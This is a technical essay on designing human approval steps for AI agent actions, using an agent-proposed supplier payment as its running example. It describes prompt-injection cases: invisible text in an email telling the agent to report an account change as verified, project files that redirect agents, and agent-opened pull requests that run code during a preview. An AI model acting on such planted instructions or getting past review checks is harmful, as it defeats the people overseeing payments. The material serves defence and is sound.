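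AWS's newer advice on agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends most of the same sequence. In it, an approval application holds the credentials and passes on the decision, and reviewers read the supporting material in the same authenticated interface where they decide. For people who approve by email without access to that interface, AWS suggests links to the supporting documents that expire after a short time. Expiry limits how long a forwarded link works, but it does not stop a scanner from opening the link on delivery. That is tolerable for a link that only displays a document, although anyone who has the link can read the supplier's invoice. The same page refers developers to the Step Functions tutorial as a worked example. A developer who copied the tutorial's code would get links that record a decision when opened, and a log without the reviewer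 identity AWS asks for.

### What one click saves

If a manager reviews 20 requests a day, extra steps that take 30 seconds per request add ten minutes a day, and more on a phone with an awkward sign-in. If the manager is already signed in, the extra steps are just opening a page and pressing a button.

Approvers spend some of that time reading, which is the purpose of the review. AWS notes that the material behind an agent's decision is often too large for a notification. An approver who answers from the email alone may not see that the supplier's account number has changed. An email also goes out of date. If a colleague has phoned the supplier and refused the payment, the page can show the refusal, but the email will still show the payment as awaiting approval.

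Levine and Herkula's standard for mailing lists, RFC 8058, instead removes the confirmation page. Senders had added these pages because scanners kept unsubscribing people. But someone who finds it hard to leave a list may report its messages as junk, which makes it harder for the sender to reach everyone else. Developers of mail programs also wanted to unsubscribe users in the background, where nobody would see a confirmation page.

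Under RFC 8058, the sender adds a header to the message announcing that one-click unsubscribing is available, and signs the headers. When the user asks to unsubscribe, the mail program sends a POST request containing the fixed text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click". A scanner that only fetches the unsubscribe link sends a GET request, so the server can treat the two differently. The mail program must have the user's consent before it sends the POST, but the standard doesn't specify how to get it. The POST must not include cookies or login details, so the link should instead contain a hard-to-forge code that identifies the subscriber and the list.

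An approval system can borrow one part of this by having the same address display a page in response to a GET and act only on a POST. The rest suits low-stakes actions. Levine and Herkula accept that anyone with access to the message can unsubscribe its recipient. A person who loses a newsletter this way can sign up again, but a company may not recover $48,000 from a thief's account. Leaving out the login also protects the subscriber's privacy, whereas an approval must be traceable to someone with the authority to give it.

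Elastic's *waitForApproval* also warns customers not to use one-click links for anything destructive, hard to reverse or likely to affect live systems. These links, sent in Slack messages, let people approve or reject an action without signing in. The sample on the same page, however, uses them to ask whether to isolate a computer from the network. Isolation can be undone, but cutting off the wrong server could stop a business from working, so the example seems inconsistent with the warning.

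Buttons inside a chat program are a compromise. *Human-in-the-Loop with Chat SDK and Workflow SDK* (Sabic, 2026) shows how to pause a job on an approval card in a chat and resume it when someone clicks. The card has no decision link for a preview program to fetch. In ByteChef's version, Slack and several other services can sign the message that reports the click, which lets ByteChef record who approved. Mattermost, another chat service, sends an unsigned message, so ByteChef leaves the name blank. With a signed message, the reviewer can decide with one click and the company knows who decided, provided that the chat account is secure. That could suit a small refund to a known customer. For the supplier's payment, the manager needs to compare two account numbers, an invoice and an email that may be forged, and a chat card has little room for them.

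## Producing a preview without running any of the action

When the finance manager opens the request, the page can show details already on file, such as the amount and the old and new account numbers. The manager may also want to know what would happen if the payment were made, for example whether the bank would accept it and what fee it would charge. A program has to work that out, and running the action is the most accurate way to do so.

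The system can prepare the preview when the agent proposes the payment and store the result, as suggested earlier for the paid account lookup. Opening the page then has no effect on the payment, but the program that prepares the preview might send the money before the manager has received the notice. PostgreSQL, Terraform, Kubernetes and LangGraph have each had a version of this problem, and their documentation describes four different remedies.

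### PostgreSQL executes the command it explains

Suppose the agent also wants to replace the supplier's old account number on every unpaid invoice, using a single database command. The review page should show how many invoices would change. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, has an EXPLAIN command that may help. According to PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN*, the plain form shows how the database would carry out a command without running it, and estimates the time and number of rows involved. These estimates depend on stored statistics that can be out of date.

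Adding ANALYZE to EXPLAIN makes the database execute the command and report real times and row counts. The database discards the rows that a read-only command finds, but a command that updates invoices still changes them. A developer who used EXPLAIN ANALYZE to get an accurate count for the page would redirect every unpaid invoice to the new account before the manager had seen the request.

The `ANALYZE` option of PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` runs the command so that users can check the database's estimates against what actually happens. Its designers assumed that users would know this. The manual has a prominent warning, but the name suggests that the option only describes the command. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Johnston (2020) told PostgreSQL's developers that the behaviour was not self-evident.

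The manual's remedy is to run the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards together, and then discard the changes with ROLLBACK. In the discussion that Johnston started, Robert Haas pointed out that if the database did this automatically, each rollback would use up a transaction number, so with frequent use the database would need some maintenance sooner. Tom Lane replied that the feature would only automate what people already did by hand.

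A rollback restores only what the transaction changed in the database. If changing an account number also triggers an email to the supplier, the rollback can't recall the email. The preview program would also need permission to update invoices, which goes against the earlier advice to give it an account that can only read. For a simple count, the program can avoid both problems by running a read-only query that counts the same invoices.

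### Terraform's plan can run code from the proposal

HashiCorp's Terraform lets a company describe its servers, networks and permissions in configuration files. Its plan step compares the files with what exists and lists the changes needed, and its apply step makes those changes. If an agent proposes a new configuration for the servers behind the accounts system, the plan is the obvious preview to show a reviewer.

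Terraform looks up current information for the plan through components called data sources. HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data* explains that Terraform normally does this during planning, so that the plan shows real values, and that it can only read from data sources. However, a data source is itself code. HashiCorp's *Data Sources*, a guide for people who write them, describes them as "intended to have no side-effects", which is a request to the author. Terraform's *External Data Source* documents one that runs any program the configuration names and passes it all the environment variables visible to Terraform, which often include passwords and keys. The page says the program is expected to have no observable side effects, but describes nothing that would prevent them.

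Whoever writes the configuration can therefore choose code that runs during the preview. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform security model*, which covers the company's hosted service, states that plan and apply can both execute arbitrary code with access to the same variables and stored records. HashiCorp therefore considers permission to plan equivalent to permission to write. The separate plan permission is meant to prevent accidents rather than attacks. By default, the service runs a plan when someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to a code repository), unless the request comes from a separate copy of the repository. An agent that can open pull requests could thus run its code before anyone has read it.

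The remedy is to give the plan step fewer permissions than the apply step. HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider* shows how to set up separate roles for planning and applying in Amazon's cloud, so that the planning role can be limited to reading. Terraform uses one role for both steps unless a company sets separate ones.

A read-only role stops a plan from using that role to change servers, but a malicious configuration can still read secrets and send them out. HashiCorp says it cannot prevent such leaks and advises turning off automatic plans if untrusted people can open pull requests. Terraform can also save a plan to apply later, which helps tie an approval to what the reviewer saw, but the code in the configuration has already run by the time the plan is saved.

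Side effects in a data source can cause problems even without an attacker. A developer in *Data source side effects*, a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, had written a data source that stored login details in memory for a later step. The details were gone when that step ran, because planning and applying don't share memory. One reply warned that Terraform sometimes postpones reading a data source until the apply step, so its side effects can happen before or after the approval.

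### Kubernetes refuses a dry run it cannot vouch for

Kubernetes, which runs applications across groups of machines, had a dry-run option that worked only on the user's own computer. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that this option could not show what the server does to a request. The server fills in missing settings and runs its own checks, and other programs can alter the request before the server stores it. The developers therefore built a dry run into the server, which processes the request as usual and returns the result without saving it.

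Leaving out the last step makes a dry run harmless only if the earlier steps have no side effects. Those steps can include admission webhooks, which are separate programs that the server consults before accepting a request. A webhook may change something elsewhere, such as a record in another system. Kubernetes' own components can also have side effects. *KEP-576* (2018), a Kubernetes design document, gives the example of the quota controller, which reduces the available quota while it handles a request. Developers of such components could assume that a separate process would later correct any figures that a failed request left wrong. But a reviewer who ran many dry runs could use up the quota faster than that process restored it.

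Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* requires a webhook's author to declare either that the webhook never has side effects or that it suppresses them during a dry run. If a dry run would reach a webhook without such a declaration, the server fails the dry run without calling the webhook, and the reviewer gets an error instead of a preview. An author can make a false declaration, as with the Model Context Protocol's hints, but here the server itself enforces the cautious response to a missing one.

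According to the Kubernetes API documentation, a preview request must contain `dryRun=All`. If a developer writes `dryRun` without the value, the server makes the change. The server also requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so the preview program must hold credentials that could carry out the action. A company could limit the danger by keeping those credentials in a small separate service that adds `dryRun=All` to every request, and letting the review page get previews only from that service.

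Some values in the preview, such as identifiers and network ports, will also probably differ from those in the real run, because the server generates new ones for each request.

### LangGraph repeats the work done before the pause

LangGraph, a toolkit from the company LangChain, lets developers build an agent out of steps called nodes. A developer can pause a node with a function named `interrupt`, which saves the agent's state and passes a question to a person. According to LangChain, once the person answers, LangGraph restarts the node from its beginning rather than continuing from the same line, so any code before the pause runs again.

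Suppose a node creates a draft payment of $48,000 at the bank to find out the fee, shows the fee to the manager and pauses. When the manager answers, the node runs that code again and creates a second draft. This happens even if the manager refuses, because a refusal also resumes the node. The second draft might also have a different fee from the one the manager saw.

The repetition grows if a developer puts the question in a loop that asks again after each invalid answer. LangChain warns that the code repeats one pass through the loop after the first answer, two after the second, and so on. If each pass emailed the manager before asking, a manager who gave a valid answer on the fourth try would receive 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 repeated emails on top of the four intended ones.

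*Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer's post on LangChain's forum, describes nodes whose work was meant to run once so that a person could check it, but runs again when the node resumes. The developer found an internal marker that shows whether a node is resuming, but it also appears during automatic retries. The alternative was to split each node in two, which the developer called "ceremony forced by the runtime".

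LangChain recommends moving side effects into a separate node in this way, putting them after the pause, or making them idempotent so that repeating them does no further harm. In the accounts example, one node could create the draft, a second could ask the manager and a third could release the payment. The first node would have finished before the pause, so the manager's answer would not rerun it. If the draft exists only to find out the fee, looking it up in the bank's price list would be simpler.

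Other frameworks have related faults. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. It also reports that a LangGraph maintainer confirmed the re-execution problem and said the framework's architecture made it hard to fix.

### Choosing how to make the preview

A preview program can describe the stored request, simulate the action on a copy, start a dry run on the live system, or run the action and undo it. For the supplier's payment, the four methods compare as follows.

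| Method | What the manager could learn | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static description of the stored request | The amount and both account numbers, but not the bank's response | Low | Small, if the program can only read |
| Simulation on a copy of the accounts | The new balances and any duplicate invoice, if the copy is current | High, because someone must maintain the copy | The copy may still have a working connection to the bank |
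| Dry run at the bank | The bank's own checks and its fee | Moderate, if the bank offers one | A wrong setting sends the money |
| Run and then undo | The actual result | High, because every effect needs a reversal | The money may not come back |

The static description has the lowest fidelity, but it works well for the manager here because the best sign of fraud is a changed account number, which the stored records show. A dry run at the bank would add little, because a thief's account can pass the same technical checks as the supplier's. Like the executor in Vuppala's design, the preview program should take the values from the stored record, not from the agent. Displaying the description requires separate precautions.

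A copy is more useful when an action's consequences are hard to see from the request. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a cyberattack response system that first tries each countermeasure on a model of the company's network. This can reveal, for instance, that isolating a suspicious machine would cut off the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find one another. Similarly, the accounts department has more reason to use a copy for the command that updates every unpaid invoice than for a single payment.

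An AI model can also predict the result. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has a model predict the next page before it clicks Purchase. This does not involve the live site, so it cannot trigger a purchase, but the prediction can be wrong. A review screen would need to label the prediction as such, or the manager might mistake it for the bank's response.

*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a separate copy of the data and holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole sequence. A review screen built on this could show the manager the exact email and payment waiting in the outbox, but not the bank's reply, because the bank would not yet have received anything.

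Running an action and then undoing it works best when the system controls everything the action touches. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) sets out a formal version for coding agents, in which the environment keeps a command's changes if the command succeeds and returns to its earlier state if it fails. A preview would need a stricter rule, under which the system returns to the earlier state even after success and keeps only a description of the changes to show the reviewer. The method restores files from a saved checkpoint, so it cannot recover money that has reached another bank.

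*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before any destructive action, but acknowledges the same limit. For effects outside the system, the usual substitute is a compensating action, a second action that offsets the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) ranks rollback as the most demanding of its six controls, partly because it needs a compensating action for every effect. Some effects have no real opposite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends undo buttons and dry runs, but notes that after an email is sent, the best alternative may be a follow-up message.

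*POLAR* (2026) criticises several agent systems with undo features because people can inspect the reversal only after the action has run. *SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to write a reversal script for each action it proposes, so an analyst can see in advance how to undo it. The script is a sensible safeguard for an approved action, but it does not justify running the action to produce a preview.

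### When no harmless preview exists

If an accurate preview would require running part of the action, the simplest choice is to show less. The page should state what is missing, for example "The bank has not checked this account." If it left the space blank, the manager might assume that the check had passed. Terraform's plan output similarly marks information that Terraform cannot read until the apply step.

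The other choice is to treat the preview as an action that needs its own approval. An engineer could read a proposed Terraform configuration as plain text, approve running the plan, and decide on the changes after seeing the result. The engineer must be able to understand the first request from a static description, or that request would need its own preview. Approval to run the plan must not count towards approving the changes.

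To check the supplier's new account, the agent might propose sending it $1. This test moves money and could reveal to a thief that the company has accepted the new details, so it should have its own approval request showing the amount and the recipient. The manager would have good reason to refuse, because the payment would go through even if the account belonged to a thief. The manager could learn more, without moving any money, by calling the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the email arrived.

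## Displaying untrusted content without exposing the reviewer

With a stored preview, nothing has to run when the finance manager opens the request, but the browser still has to display the preview, and much of its content comes from outside the company. The new account number arrived in an email, a stranger may have made the PDF invoice, and the agent wrote its explanation after reading both. If any of this contains a remote image or a script, the manager's browser may fetch or run it on the manager's computer and with the manager's login.

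That login can usually do more than the agent, which can only propose payments. Open WebUI is a program for running AI chat and agents on a company's own servers. Its *Agentic Application Risks* describes a similar limit, under which an agent acting for a user cannot exceed that user's privileges. This protects the company from the agent, but it also means that a user who inspects the agent's work has at least as much authority as the agent. Hostile text that achieves little through the agent may achieve more if it reaches the reviewer's browser.

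OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software risks, issued one for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP ASI09*, a summary of one entry by the security company PointGuard AI, includes "consent laundering via read-only previews", where a preview has side effects that people do not expect because they think of inspection as safe. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page based on the list, states that a preview must not change anything or make any network calls. Until late 2025, Windows file previews could make network calls.

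### Why Windows stopped previewing downloaded files

The preview pane in Windows File Explorer shows the contents of whichever file the user selects. A user only had to select a malicious file for an attacker to be able to steal login information through the pane, according to a BleepingComputer report relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Disables Preview In File Explorer To Block Attacks*.

Microsoft (2025) explains that the file could contain HTML tags pointing to content stored elsewhere, which the preview would fetch. If the tags pointed to an attacker's file server, Windows could try to sign in there with NTLM, an old login protocol, and send the server a hash, a scrambled value derived from the user's password. The attacker may be able to use the hash to break into the account.

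Microsoft engineer Eric Lawrence explains in *Windows Shell Previews* (2025), a post on the personal blog text/plain, why existing protections did not prevent the leak. Browsers let a page request addresses that begin with "file:" only if the page came from such an address. File Explorer opens a download from the local disk, so the download met that condition. Previewers also run with low privileges by default, but a low-privilege process can still make the connection that leaks the hash.

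Microsoft's updates of October 14, 2025 stopped File Explorer from previewing any file that carries the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to browser downloads and email attachments, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Disables Downloaded File Previews to Block NTLM Hash Leaks* explains. They also stopped it from previewing files on shared drives that Windows classes as part of the internet. Lawrence calls the fix a "blunt instrument" because it blocks PDF files too, although they typically cannot fetch outside material in this way. If the finance manager saves the supplier's PDF invoice and selects it, a warning appears in place of the invoice.

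The warning tells people who trust the file and its source to "open it to view its contents". This is odd advice for someone who wanted a preview in order to decide whether to trust the file. Opening it usually loads it in a full program, which can do more than a preview pane. Lawrence notes that, after the change, an attacker needs the victim to open the file to leak the hash, and the warning advises anyone already persuaded to trust the file to do so.

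Some users wanted the old behaviour back. One called the update "stupid" in a comment on Lawrence's post. Lawrence had already warned that reversing the update brings back the leak, but supplied a file to reverse it. Another commenter, whose employer had locked the setting, asked how to get around the lock without involving the IT department. People who need to see a document will look for another way if the safe one is gone. A review system should therefore offer a safe copy of the invoice, described later in this section, as well as a warning.

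### Reading a project before trusting it

Programmers have the manager's problem when they download a stranger's code to check whether it is safe. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, can run parts of a project while somebody reads it. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) gives the example of a linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes. After a simple edit, the editor may load a linter from the project's own folder, so a malicious project can supply a malicious linter. At first, the VS Code team added a permission prompt each time somebody found such a weakness. Users had to answer several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project.

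In 2021 the team introduced a single decision, called Workspace Trust, about the whole folder. Until the user trusts a folder, it stays in Restricted Mode, in which people can read and edit the text but the editor tries not to run anything from the project. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* gives the reason for each restriction:

| What Restricted Mode disables or limits | Why |
|---|---|
| AI agents | Any file an agent reads could contain instructions that redirect it |
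| Terminal | Command shells can run start-up scripts stored in the folder |
| Tasks | The project's author writes them, and they can run programs |
| Debugging | Starting a debugging session can run programs |
| Some project settings | They can name a program for the editor to run |
| Extensions that have not declared support for the mode | They may run code or follow a harmful setting |

A text editor can safely display a file full of hostile instructions, but an agent with terminal access might follow them. If the accounts department adds an AI assistant to the review page to summarise invoices, the assistant should have no tools that can act on the payment. Microsoft warns that Restricted Mode cannot stop a malicious extension that the user has already installed.

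The team tried an unobtrusive design before the 2021 release. Folders opened in Restricted Mode, small icons marked them as untrusted, and the editor asked for trust only when a feature needed it. Dias reports that people ignored the notices and rarely granted trust through them. In user studies, participants thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. The team switched to a large dialog that appeared as soon as someone opened a new folder and asked whether they trusted its authors.

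Nobody could miss the dialog, but people had to decide whether to trust a folder before they had seen what was in it. Dias avoided this by keeping unfamiliar code in a separate folder and turning the dialog off, so that such projects opened in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top. Version 1.126, released on June 24, 2026, made Restricted Mode with a banner, instead of the dialog, the default. Visual Studio Code (2026) explains that people can now browse the code first and trust the folder when they are ready. The same release removed a "Trust Parent" button, which applied trust to the whole parent folder but looked just like the "Trust" button beside it, so people could easily press it by mistake.

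A banner is easier to notice than the first design's small icons, but some people may again mistake a disabled feature for a fault. A payment page can reduce this confusion with a note on what has been left out, such as "This email contained two images, which are not shown."

Once somebody trusts a folder, the editor saves the decision, applies it to every subfolder and does not ask again. The decision can also cover things the person never considered. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that a trusted project's configuration files can start Model Context Protocol servers, which supply tools to agents, without another prompt. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says trust permits access or execution but "doesn't certify that every result or action is safe". The accounts department should be wary of adding a similar "trust this supplier"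 option. The sender of the doubtful email claims to be a supplier the company has trusted for years, and a review page that relaxed its precautions for trusted suppliers would also relax them for anyone posing as one.

### Zed, Cursor and files that an agent has changed

Zed, another code editor, adopted a similar mode in December 2025, after a security researcher reported that opening a project could start programs named in the project's settings. Swanson (2025), in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*, explains that new projects now open in Restricted Mode, with an indicator in the title bar. Until the user trusts the project, Zed ignores its settings and does not start the language servers (programs that analyse code) or Model Context Protocol servers configured there. VS Code adopted a similar opening screen six months later.

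Zed also stores trust separately for each machine, so trusting a folder on a laptop does not trust the same path on a remote server. Users can choose to trust every project automatically, though Swanson advises most of them not to. If they later turn that option off and restart, Zed keeps only the trust they granted by hand, so projects that were trusted automatically do not look as if somebody had approved them.

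The Hacker News (2025) reported that Cursor, an AI code editor derived from VS Code, shipped with Workspace Trust turned off, so opening a malicious folder could run code immediately. Cursor later closed a report of a related flaw partly because an attack required the user to clone (copy) or open a hostile project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. Manifold, which had reported the flaw, replied that cloning projects is what the product is for. This objection applies even more to a review screen, because reviewers have to open untrusted content as part of their job.

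Restrictions also have to take effect before anything loads. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug, since fixed, that could cause Anthropic's Claude Code to run a project's code before the user accepted the trust dialog.

A folder that was safe when the user trusted it can become unsafe after an agent has worked in it. Docker's *Workspace trust* covers agents that run in sandboxes, which isolate them from the rest of the computer. By default, the agent still works directly on the user's project folder, so its changes appear there immediately. Docker advises users to treat these changes like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor. Some project files can run code when the user builds the project or merely opens it in an editor. If the user has already trusted the folder in VS Code, it will not open in Restricted Mode, so opening it to review the agent's work may run code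 the agent wrote.

Docker also warns that `git diff`, the usual command for seeing what has changed, does not show Git hooks, which are scripts that run when a programmer saves or publishes changes. It therefore tells users to list the hooks separately. Running `git diff` does not execute them.

### Images that report the view

An image in the supplier's email can reveal to the sender that someone has opened the message. If the image's web address is unique to that message, the sender's server can also record each time a browser fetches it. A thief who sees that someone has opened the email four times in an hour may guess that the payment is under review and telephone to hurry it along.

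The simplest defence is to show the email as plain text. If the images matter, the system can copy them when the email arrives and serve the copies from its own server. The sender then learns only that a program processed the message on delivery. If the server fetched the images only when the manager opened the page, it would hide the manager's network address but still show the sender when the manager viewed the email.

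Developers may forget to remove an outside image, so the server should also send a content security policy, which tells the browser where the page may load material from. If the policy names only the company's own server, the browser will refuse to fetch the image. The policy does not reliably stop the manager from clicking a link, so the page should show each link's full address as unclickable text. This also lets the manager see when a link labelled with the supplier's name leads somewhere else.

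### Scripts that run as the reviewer

A script in the displayed material can do more than an image, because it may be able to act within the reviewer's session. OSV's *CVE-2026-70492* (2026) describes a flaw in how Open WebUI displayed mathematical formulas in chat messages. After one type of rendering failure, the software inserted the formula's original text into the page as HTML, and any script in that text ran in the viewer's browser. The script could steal the viewer's session token, a code that shows the browser has logged in. If the viewer was an administrator, the attacker could take over the account. Open WebUI fixed the flaw in version 0.11.0.

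The error-handling code lacked escaping, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-70492* (2026). Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as the "<" that begins a tag, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. A page has to escape untrusted text everywhere it appears, including in error messages and fallbacks. Developers seldom see these in normal use, but an attacker can trigger them by sending malformed content.

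An agent that has read a hostile email may repeat parts of it, so the payment page should escape the agent's explanation as carefully as it escapes the email. According to PointGuard AI's *LLM Output Triggers Stored XSS in Discourse (CVE-2026-27740)*, the forum software Discourse displayed text from a language model without cleaning it first, so a script in that text could run when somebody viewed the page.

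Some documents are hard to read as plain text, and a page can show these in a frame, which is a separate page embedded in the main one. Browsers can restrict what a frame does, but the developer can undo the restrictions. Browsers separate pages by origin, meaning the protocol, host name and port in their address, and a script in one origin normally cannot read a page from another. OffSeq's *GHSA-vjm7-m4xh-7wrc* describes another Open WebUI flaw, in which the frame was allowed both to run scripts and to count as part of the main site. Together, these permissions cancelled the protection, because scripts in the frame could read the main page.

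It is safer to serve the document from a separate origin that has no login, with scripts turned off in the frame. A different registered domain is better than another subdomain of the company's site, because browsers treat subdomains of one domain as the same site when deciding whether to attach certain cookies to a request.

### A session that can only read

SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-70492* recommends keeping session tokens in cookies that scripts cannot read, along with a strict content security policy. The cookies stop a script from stealing the token, but a script running in the manager's page can still send a request to release the payment, and the browser will attach the cookie.

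If untrusted content runs a script in the reviewer's session, the damage depends on what that session is allowed to do. OffSeq's *GHSA-xc8p-9rr6-97r2* describes an Open WebUI flaw that let a document cited in a chat run a script when somebody previewed it. Previewing the same document could get an ordinary user's session stolen, but if an administrator previewed it, an attacker who combined the flaw with a second one might have been able to run code on the server.

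When a manager signs in to look at a payment request, the server can issue a read-only session and reject any attempt to approve, refuse or edit a payment from it. The server has to enforce this limit because a script could send an approval even if the page hid the buttons. The manager gets the authority to decide on the payment in a separate step. A script that got past the other defences could still read whatever the session can read, so the session should cover only the requests assigned to that manager.

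The IETF draft suggests separate cookies for reading and writing, but these do not protect against a script inside the page. A read-only session closes this gap because the browser has no writing cookie to send. The protection fails if the manager has an administrator's session open on the same site in another tab, because browsers share cookies between tabs. Reviewing on a separate site or in a separate browser profile avoids this.

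A read-only web session does not protect the manager's Windows login, which the File Explorer flaw exposed. The page should therefore display the invoice so that the manager does not have to download it.

### Text that differs from what the reviewer sees

Plain text can also deceive. Unicode, the standard character set for most of the world's writing systems, includes some characters that are invisible and others that change the order in which text appears, so that Arabic or Hebrew can be mixed with English. An attacker can use the reordering characters to make code look different from what the computer will run, as GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) explains.

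GitHub (2025) added a warning for hidden text, which can be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI". In the accounts department, the supplier's email could contain an invisible instruction for the agent to describe the account change as already verified. The manager would see an ordinary email and the agent's claim that the change was verified, but could not tell where that claim came from.

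Look-alike letters are harder to catch. *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), a post on daniel.haxx.se by the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes a test by contributor James Fuller. Fuller proposed a large clean-up of some scripts in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet. No human reviewer or automated test caught the change. GitHub's comparison view can mark such a letter as changed, but the old and new versions look the same, so a reviewer may take the mark for a harmless quirk. The project now automatically rejects non-ASCII characters (anything outside the basic English letters, digits and symbols), except for a short list of allowed characters and files.

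If a bank's account numbers allow only digits and basic Latin letters, the payment server should reject a number that contains anything else. It cannot apply this rule to names, because a supplier's name may be Greek or Polish. Instead, it can compare the character codes in the supplier's name and email address with those on file. It can then describe any difference in plain language, such as "One letter in this address is Cyrillic," so that the manager does not have to look for differences that are invisible on screen.

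Warnings about invisible characters can flag harmless text. In *Bug Report*, osep_redmine (2023) complains that Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting service, warned of "unexpected and malicious results" from invisible characters in a help file. Bitbucket had highlighted only a non-breaking space (which keeps two words on the same line) at the end of a footnote. A manager who sees that warning on every second invoice will soon stop reading it, so the payment page should save its strongest warnings for the fields that determine where the money goes.

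### What a bare display costs

The table shows what each defence would do by itself if the supplier's email were hostile.

| Defence used alone | Image reports the view | Script tries to release the payment | Script sends the page's details to an outsider | Look-alike letter in an address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped plain text | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| No requests to outside servers | Stopped | Not stopped | Mostly stopped | Not stopped |
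| Email shown from a separate site | Not stopped | Stopped | Can send only the email itself | Not stopped |
| Read-only session | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Character check | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Flagged |

Escaped plain text combined with a character check covers every column if everything is escaped. The other defences limit the damage when a developer forgets to escape something.

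Plain text is also the defence that makes the reviewer's job hardest. An invoice stripped of its layout can become a run of numbers in which the manager cannot tell a unit price from a total. VS Code's developers have been moving towards more formatting. GitHub (2026) announced that programmers can now view changes to Markdown documents, which are text files with simple formatting marks, as a formatted page instead of raw source. If the safe display is unreadable, the manager will probably download the invoice and open it in a full PDF program, as the File Explorer warning suggests.

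Formatting is poor evidence that an invoice is genuine, because a thief can copy a logo and letterhead from an old one. The facts that matter most in this case are the account numbers, the amount and the sender's address, and plain text shows them just as well. The manager needs the layout mainly to make sense of the rest.

To show the invoice's layout, a program with no login and no network connection can turn each page into an image when the agent proposes the payment. The review page can then show these images beside the extracted text. The images have no scripts or working links and fetch nothing from outside. The text must stay too, because the manager may want to search it or use a screen reader. Showing both also makes one kind of fraud easier to spot. If a sentence appears in the text but not in the image, someone may have hidden it there for the agent to read.

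## Making approval a separate and deliberate act

The finance manager can now read the payment request without changing it, but the page still needs an Approve button. People click, scroll and press keys as they read, and any of these actions can trigger the button. Approval should require an action that a reviewer is unlikely to perform by accident and that the agent cannot perform at all.

### Firefox's delay on security dialogs

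jruderman, in *pop up XPInstall/security dialog when user is about to click*, warned Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in 2002 that a web page could install software by predicting when and where a visitor would click. In one version of the attack, the page runs a game in which the player clicks on objects. It measures the player's speed and opens an installation dialog just before the next click, which then lands on Install. A keyboard version tells the player to hold down the "i" key to shoot, because the same key chooses Install once the dialog appears.

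People cannot react fast enough to stop clicking when a dialog appears. jruderman clicked repeatedly where Internet Explorer's Yes button would appear, planning to stop upon seeing the dialog, but the toolbar it offered installed anyway.

Mozilla's developers considered opening the dialog at a random place on the screen, but this would only make the attack less reliable and would not help against the keyboard version. Some preferred a checkbox that the user had to tick first. jruderman replied that a game could also train people to press Tab and Space in quick succession. The developers settled on a delay before the button that accepts the installation works, so a click already under way has no effect.

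Their 2004 patch set the delay at two seconds. The first version also disabled Cancel, and jruderman objected that Cancel should always work. A working Cancel button lets someone who did not expect the dialog dismiss it at once, and clicking it by accident installs nothing.

aswan, in *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, reopened the subject in 2017. One developer in that discussion called the original two seconds "ridiculous" and the visible countdown even more so. The delay only has to cover the time a person needs to notice a prompt and react, so somebody who reads the prompt should never notice the delay. For that purpose the developer thought 500 milliseconds, Firefox's value for permission prompts, might be too short. The developer preferred the one second that Firefox used for other dialogs, unless users turned out to notice it or to need a second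 click.

The delay is useless if it runs out while nobody can see the prompt. A page can trigger a permission prompt, cover it with another window, and close that window just as the visitor clicks on it, so that the click lands on Allow. jruderman had foreseen this in 2002 and proposed starting the delay when the dialog gains focus, that is, when it starts receiving the user's keystrokes. In later versions of Firefox, the delay restarted only by accident, until a fix elsewhere in the code removed that behaviour. The 2017 patch added two lines to restart it deliberately. A tester on Linux then found that a first click on an inactive window still granted permission, because Firefox handled the click before it registered that the window was active again.

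A double click can cause the same kind of mistake. Mozilla's *Missing delay following user click events in protocol handler dialog* (2016) describes a bug in which Firefox treated a double click as two single clicks and could send the second to a dialog that had just opened. A review page can have this fault even without an attacker. If the manager double-clicks Approve and the page immediately loads the next payment with its button in the same place, the second click approves a payment the manager has never seen.

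The simplest remedy is to return to the list after each decision. If the page does load the next request, Approve should stay inactive for a second after the request becomes visible. This delay should restart whenever the window regains focus or a late-loading image moves the button. At 20 requests a day, it adds at most 20 seconds to the manager's work. A reviewer or a program can wait a second without reading anything, although some Firefox users assumed the delay in that browser was there to make them read the dialog.

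### Default buttons and the keyboard

In most browsers the Space bar scrolls the page, but if a button has focus, Space presses that button instead. Developers sometimes give the main button focus when a page opens so that people can answer quickly. If a review page gives focus to its approve button in this way, a manager who pressed Space to read the rest of an invoice would approve the payment.

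The Enter key causes a similar problem in forms. When someone presses Enter in a text field, the browser normally submits the form as if they had clicked its first submit button. If the manager has to type the last four digits of the new account number, as suggested earlier, pressing Enter after the last digit could send the approval. A developer can avoid this by making Approve a button that does not submit the form by default, so that the page sends the decision only when the manager presses that button.

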